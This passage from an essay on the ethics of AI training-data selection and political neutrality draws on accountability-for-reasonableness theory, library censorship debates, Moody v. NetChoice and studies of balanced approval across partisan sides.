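*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* (2006), a study of a Ugandan hospital, explains that "fair-minded" people seek to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. A supporter of the party that lost the disputed election could accept "The article invented a vote count" as a relevant reason, but could not be expected to accept "The article helped your party."

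The developer is weakest on enforcement because it appoints the board that supervises it. *Who decides who goes first?* (2025) argues that the choice of who makes a decision can itself make that decision more or less fair and legitimate. That is a good reason to keep outsiders on the panel even if the developer's staff know more about training data.

### Too many relevant reasons

Badano's main complaint is that almost anything counts as relevant. NICE, the body that decides which drugs the British health service must fund, starts with cost-effectiveness. It may then consider how severe the disease is, how innovative the drug is, whether the patients are children or near the end of life, and what interested parties want. No rule ranks these considerations when they conflict, so officials rely on intuition. Because nobody can inspect an intuition, an official can give in to a lobby and describe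 the result as a difficult balance.

Badano illustrates the pressure on such decisions with the breast cancer drug Herceptin. In 2005, newspapers and patient groups demanded it for early-stage cancer before regulators had assessed its safety for that use. One local health authority insisted on waiting for a licence, but reversed its decision after the health secretary met its staff. Badano accepts that publishing reasons would have helped, since no official would openly cite pressure from a minister. But officials who can choose from a long list of respectable reasons can give one of those instead.

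A developer could easily write a list like NICE's. If its policy mentioned accuracy, balance, safety, clarity and local sensitivities, some combination of these would justify giving the news group's articles nearly any weight. The specimen clause is safer because it allows only one reason and sets a number in advance.

Badano also objects to adding up benefits across a population, because a large group's small gains can then outweigh one person's serious loss. Average test scores for models have the same defect. A test might have 1,000 political questions, 20 of which concern the state's treatment of a small minority. A model answers 850 correctly, including 18 of those 20. After a change, it gets all 20 wrong but answers 40 more of the others correctly. Its score rises to 872, so a developer that looked only at the total would call this an improvement.

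Badano sketches a stricter condition to replace relevance, requiring decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Since every rationing decision disappoints someone, they compare the people affected in pairs and choose the option that is most acceptable to the person who finds it least acceptable. In the example, members of the minority would have a much stronger complaint than users who missed one of the 40 other improvements. The developer also has an easier choice than a hospital, which can't spend the same money on two patients. A developer can usually restore documents about the minority without giving up much elsewhere.

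### A censor with perfect paperwork

In *Justice and procedure* (2009), Rid asks how accountability for reasonableness results in fair decisions. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a state forbids models to mention that the president's family owns shares in the national oil company. It publishes the exact wording of the ban and explains that the aim is to prevent unrest before an election. An independent tribunal hears appeals within 30 days, and a regulator checks that the tribunal follows its rules. This state has a better procedure than China, whose actual rules are much vaguer.

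The ban is still censorship, because its purpose is to keep people from learning a fact. A defender of Daniels and Sabin would answer that the ban fails their relevance condition, since fair-minded people would not accept protecting a president as a reason. But the state's reason was preventing unrest, which most people would agree is relevant to public policy. The ban meets the condition if a reason only has to bear on the subject, and fails if the reason must be good enough to justify hiding this fact from voters. Applying the stricter version requires judging the content of the decision, so the process is not enough by itself.

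Publicity makes the ban less effective, because anyone who reads the law learns about the shares, and everyone else can find out that the state has restricted the subject. A secret ban would be worse, but most people who ask a chatbot about the president will never read the law.

### An honest selector with no records

Suppose a retired archivist builds a small model to answer questions about her town's history. Her sources include 40 pamphlets from an old mayoral campaign, but she leaves out six that quote forged letters. She checked every letter against the originals and treated both candidates' pamphlets alike. She has no written policy, keeps no record and has never thought about appeals.

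She meets almost none of the four conditions, but it would be strange to call her a censor. She excluded the pamphlets because they contained forgeries, and she would have excluded the other candidate's forgeries too. Her decision was honest even though nobody wrote it down.

She has no way to show strangers that she was honest. Her neighbours may know her well enough to trust her, and she can explain her choice to anyone who asks. But if she dies or a company buys the model, nobody will be able to tell her careful exclusion from a partisan one. A large developer has this problem from the start, because its users don't know the staff and can't question them. Fiske's Californian librarians also show that sincere belief in a principle is a poor guarantee that someone follows it.

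A selector therefore owes people a fuller process when more of them rely on the choice and when it is harder for them to check. The archivist might owe her neighbours a page of notes. A developer whose model answers questions for a whole country during an election owes the public something closer to the full procedure.

### Limits on what a process can approve

The imagined state's mistake was in what it hid, so even a fair process needs some limits on its results. The most important limit is that a developer should not hide well-established facts about how people in power have used that power.

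One argument for this limit comes from the four conditions. Nobody can appeal against the omission of a fact they have never heard of. An official who can remove evidence of misconduct from a model can also remove evidence of interfering with the model, in which case publicity and enforcement fail too. Badano's stricter condition supports the same limit, because a voter who would unknowingly choose a candidate convicted of fraud has a stronger complaint than a candidate who would lose votes if the conviction were known.

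"Well-established" could cover facts documented in official records and court judgments, and anything else that reviewers with opposing politics accept after checking the evidence. "People in power" should include the developer and its owners, since in 2025 an instruction made Grok ignore some criticism of Elon Musk, who controlled the company that developed it. The limit concerns public conduct, so a developer could still filter out a minister's home address or a child's medical records.

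Hiding information is different from openly declining to give it. A homework app may refuse all political questions and send pupils elsewhere, but a general chatbot that describes a minister's career in detail should not leave out a conviction for bribery. Some true facts, such as the location of troops during a war, may be dangerous for a time, and then the model should say that it won't answer.

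Two other limits seem justified. A developer should not make its model assert something the developer knows is false, even with approval. The model must also remain able to explain the main positions in a current political dispute, because people can't judge a position, or object to how it is treated, if they never encounter it.

### Whether the limits bring politics back in

Daniels and Sabin wanted a procedure because people disagree about substance, but these limits require someone to decide what is well established. In the disputed election, the parties are fighting partly about that. A party with a majority could also declare its own claims established and accuse anyone who doubts them of hiding facts.

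Part of this objection is correct. The limits are based on the view that voters should be able to hold rulers to account, which a supporter of one-party rule would reject. Fisher and colleagues similarly argue that neutrality favours values such as tolerance and civility. A developer that adopts these limits is taking a political position and should admit it.

The position is narrow, though, and attributing each claim can avoid much of the dispute, because an answer can then include an official record without endorsing it. The parties dispute "The election was fair," but both could accept the three statements in "The commission certified a win by 12,000 votes, the losing party says officials miscounted two districts, and the court rejected its case." If a government controls the commission and the court, the model's answer can also include that fact and what independent observers found.

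If reviewers from both sides had to agree on everything, either side could veto an embarrassing fact. A court judgment should therefore count as evidence of what the court decided, whether or not both reviewers like it. The panel should still use the ordinary process for close cases, such as a credible but unproven allegation from one newspaper. The limits are useful mainly because they leave the panel no discretion over the clearest cases.

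### Where the library comparison fails

Asheim's librarian handled books that other people had written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask how much a model resembles a library's collection and how much it resembles a librarian.

Lederman and Mahowald call the first view "bibliotechnism". It treats a model as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or intentions of its own. Models often produce new sentences, which seems to count against this view, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that a new sentence can derive its meaning from existing text. When a photocopier copies a biography, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy refers to the poet because a causal chain links it to the biographer. A model's new sentences can derive meaning in a similar way, from the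 words in its training text and from patterns that make that text intelligible.

Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life matched that of the French revolutionary Robespierre. Presumably nobody in the training text had used that name for Robespierre, so the reference probably did not come from there. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him. Some philosophers hold that a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives that theory some credence should therefore treat the example as some evidence that models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim to have settled the matter, and concede that the reader's interpretation might supply the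 reference instead.

For a developer, the comparison with a library breaks down whether the model is more like a library or a librarian. Removing a book from a library doesn't alter the other books, but removing documents from a training text can change what the model writes on many subjects. Even a simple program that swaps names in existing sentences can produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", a false statement that no human wrote. If the model is more like a librarian, an omission resembles a librarian who has read a court ruling and doesn't mention it when a reader asks about the case. Developers should judge their models' answers by the standards for answering readers' questions as well as those for choosing books.

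A library also has a catalogue, so a reader can check whether it lacks a book, whereas a model has no list of the facts it could have learned. In *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, Pinnell-Stephens (2002) discussed a similar problem with the internet filters that libraries had begun to install. Some libraries said that a filter merely did what a librarian does by not buying a book. She disagreed, partly because filter companies kept their lists of blocked sites secret, so a library could not review what it was excluding. Libraries already let vendors propose books, but the library controlled every decision. She also applied Asheim's test of motive and concluded that filters existed to keep people from objectionable material, not to find them anything valuable.

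Her argument applies most directly to a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model. Like the library with its filter, the company can't see what the original developer excluded, so it can't honestly describe the exclusions as its own selection. The original developer can answer her first objection by reading a sample of what its filters remove and publishing the results. Her point about motive is less decisive for training text, because a developer can filter out forged documents without trying to shield anyone from an idea.

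Limited space doesn't justify dropping one publisher's articles from a huge training text, but it can justify leaving details out of a model's answer. A 200-word reply about an election can't include every allegation, so the model has to select by importance, as a small library does. A developer can defend a short answer that leaves out a minor complaint about one polling station, provided the model can discuss the complaint when someone asks.

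Scale is a more serious difference. A reader whose town library rejects a book can try the next town, where the librarian probably chose independently. But a few AI developers serve a very large number of people, and one change to a widely used model can remove the same fact from answers in thousands of towns on the same day. Library procedures are therefore a minimum standard for developers, since a procedure that suits a library with 20,000 readers may be too weak for a developer with 200 million users.

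### The right to be unfair

Many people would reject any demand for a fair process. A newspaper can endorse a candidate, ignore a rival and refuse to explain why, and nobody expects it to have a committee to reconsider those decisions. On this view, a private developer has the same freedom, and calling its choices illegitimate is a first step towards letting officials control them.

American law strongly supports this view. The Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. Texas barred platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared the platforms' main feeds to a newspaper's opinion page. In 1974, the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, because choosing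 what to print is the editor's job, "whether fair or unfair". It later protected the organisers of a Boston parade who admitted almost everyone but excluded a gay and lesbian group, so a platform that carries billions of posts can still claim protection for the few it rejects.

Texas said it wanted a better balance of views. Kagan answered that a government may not change what private speakers say to achieve its own idea of balance. The Court accepted that private control of popular media can be unfair, but considered government control worse. The Court's concern about government control is the best argument against a legal duty of neutrality, because the officials enforcing it would have an interest in how models describe them.

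In *Moody*, the Court sent both cases back without deciding whether the two laws were constitutional as a whole, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The ruling did not concern chatbots, and it left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether a platform makes a protected choice if it tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and uses the model to determine which posts qualify. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* suggests that her vote could decide a later case.

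Barrett's doubt probably wouldn't help anyone challenge the hypothetical developer. Its staff chose to lower the weight of one outlet's articles, and the Court most clearly protects deliberate human choices. A gap that a model inherited from the web without anyone noticing would be harder to defend as expression. American law may therefore give the strongest protection to the deliberate political changes that users have most reason to question.

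An editorial choice can be legal and still be wrong. A newspaper can lawfully leave out the mayor's conviction because the mayor is the owner's brother, but its readers can fairly call that a betrayal. The Court's phrase "fair or unfair" describes what the law permits, and the Court did not say that unfair editing was harmless. So users, journalists and business customers can demand a fair process from a developer without asking a court to impose one.

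The comparison with newspapers also has moral force when readers know what they are getting. Someone who buys a socialist magazine expects socialist arguments. A developer could sell a model that openly argues for one party, and it would owe its users honesty about that viewpoint but not balance. If someone asked about the conviction of a person on the party's own side, the model should still answer or openly decline. But the hypothetical developer offers a general assistant and has promised accurate accounts of elections, so it invites people to rely on it in a way that the magazine does not.

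### How close a model can come to neutral

If a developer could prove that its answers were neutral, users might not care how it had produced them. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove this, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden, so neither offers a reliable test. The researchers instead propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, each of which has a drawback. For instance, a model could treat all users alike, but then it couldn't tailor its answers to them. It could also mirror each user's politics, which respects their preferences but may reinforce their biases.

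A model can also be too neutral. When Fisher and colleagues asked an older Claude model about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17% of the time. The researchers thought these questions needed a direct answer.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, offer a definition that a developer can test. They ask how much people on each side of an issue approve of an answer. They first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap:

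gap = |approval from side 1 − approval from side 2|

If one answer scores 0.90 with supporters of gun control and 0.40 with opponents, another scores 0.75 and 0.74, and a refusal scores 0.30 with both, the second answer is the neutral one. The refusal has no gap between the two sides' scores, but both sides prefer the second answer.

Stray and colleagues tested this on 20 divisive American issues, using 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts. Each of 7,434 people rated four answers. On every issue, at least one answer won high approval from both sides. The most successful kind gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. Approval for these balanced answers differed between the sides by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% below people's approval for answers that took their own side. The default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama pleased liberals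 more on average, while Grok's did not.

This is encouraging evidence that a model can discuss values in a way that opponents accept. But all the participants were American, and neutrality in one setting may not carry over to another. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the political neutrality of the 11 models it studied changes with the language of the prompt.

Approval also can't show whether an answer is complete. Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. If both main parties took money from the same company, supporters of both might prefer an answer that didn't mention it. The hypothetical developer could use balanced approval to decide how its model describes each party's case, but it would still need the limit on hiding facts about the powerful.

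### Competing models and open weights

Competition might protect users better than any procedure. Fisher and colleagues describe "neutrality through diversity", in which each model may lean one way, as newspapers do, so long as people can compare models or choose one that suits them. This approach avoids giving anyone the power to define neutrality. The Supreme Court named competition law as one of the measures a government may use to protect access to many sources. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation would rather regulators act against concentration in the AI industry than judge models' output.

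Competition works best when developers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose five models each have a 10% chance of lacking a particular fact. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all five lack it is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But if half of each model's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a web crawl that missed the only report, that chance rises to about 5%, 5,000 times higher. Developers do share sources and methods. Stray and colleagues found a common lean in four of five models, which suggests that choosing another model may not bring much variety.

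Users also need a reason to switch models, and a missing fact rarely gives them one. Fisher and colleagues point out that diversity helps only if developers disclose their models' leanings, which few do. Stray and colleagues would prefer one source that people on opposing sides trust to several rival sources that each serve one camp. They accept that partisan models have a place, but think the public also needs some models that nearly everyone can rely on. Competition would therefore work better alongside published records than in place of them.

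Open weights limit a developer's control over a model more than ordinary competition does. When a developer releases the numbers that make up a model, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, remove its system prompt and train it further, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1. The developer can't secretly change a copy that someone has downloaded. An auditor can also test the same version for years, which isn't possible with a service that changes every month.

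This protection is strongest for changes made after the main training. Anyone who wants to restore facts that the developer filtered out of the training text has to find the missing documents without a list of them. Also, most people will use whatever version a company offers them.

If the hypothetical developer released its model's weights, the news group could train a copy on all 6,000 of its election articles and offer it to readers under its own name. That would be a real remedy for the group, and readers would know whose model they were using. It would do less for people who kept using the original, and nobody could tell from the weights that a minister had telephoned.
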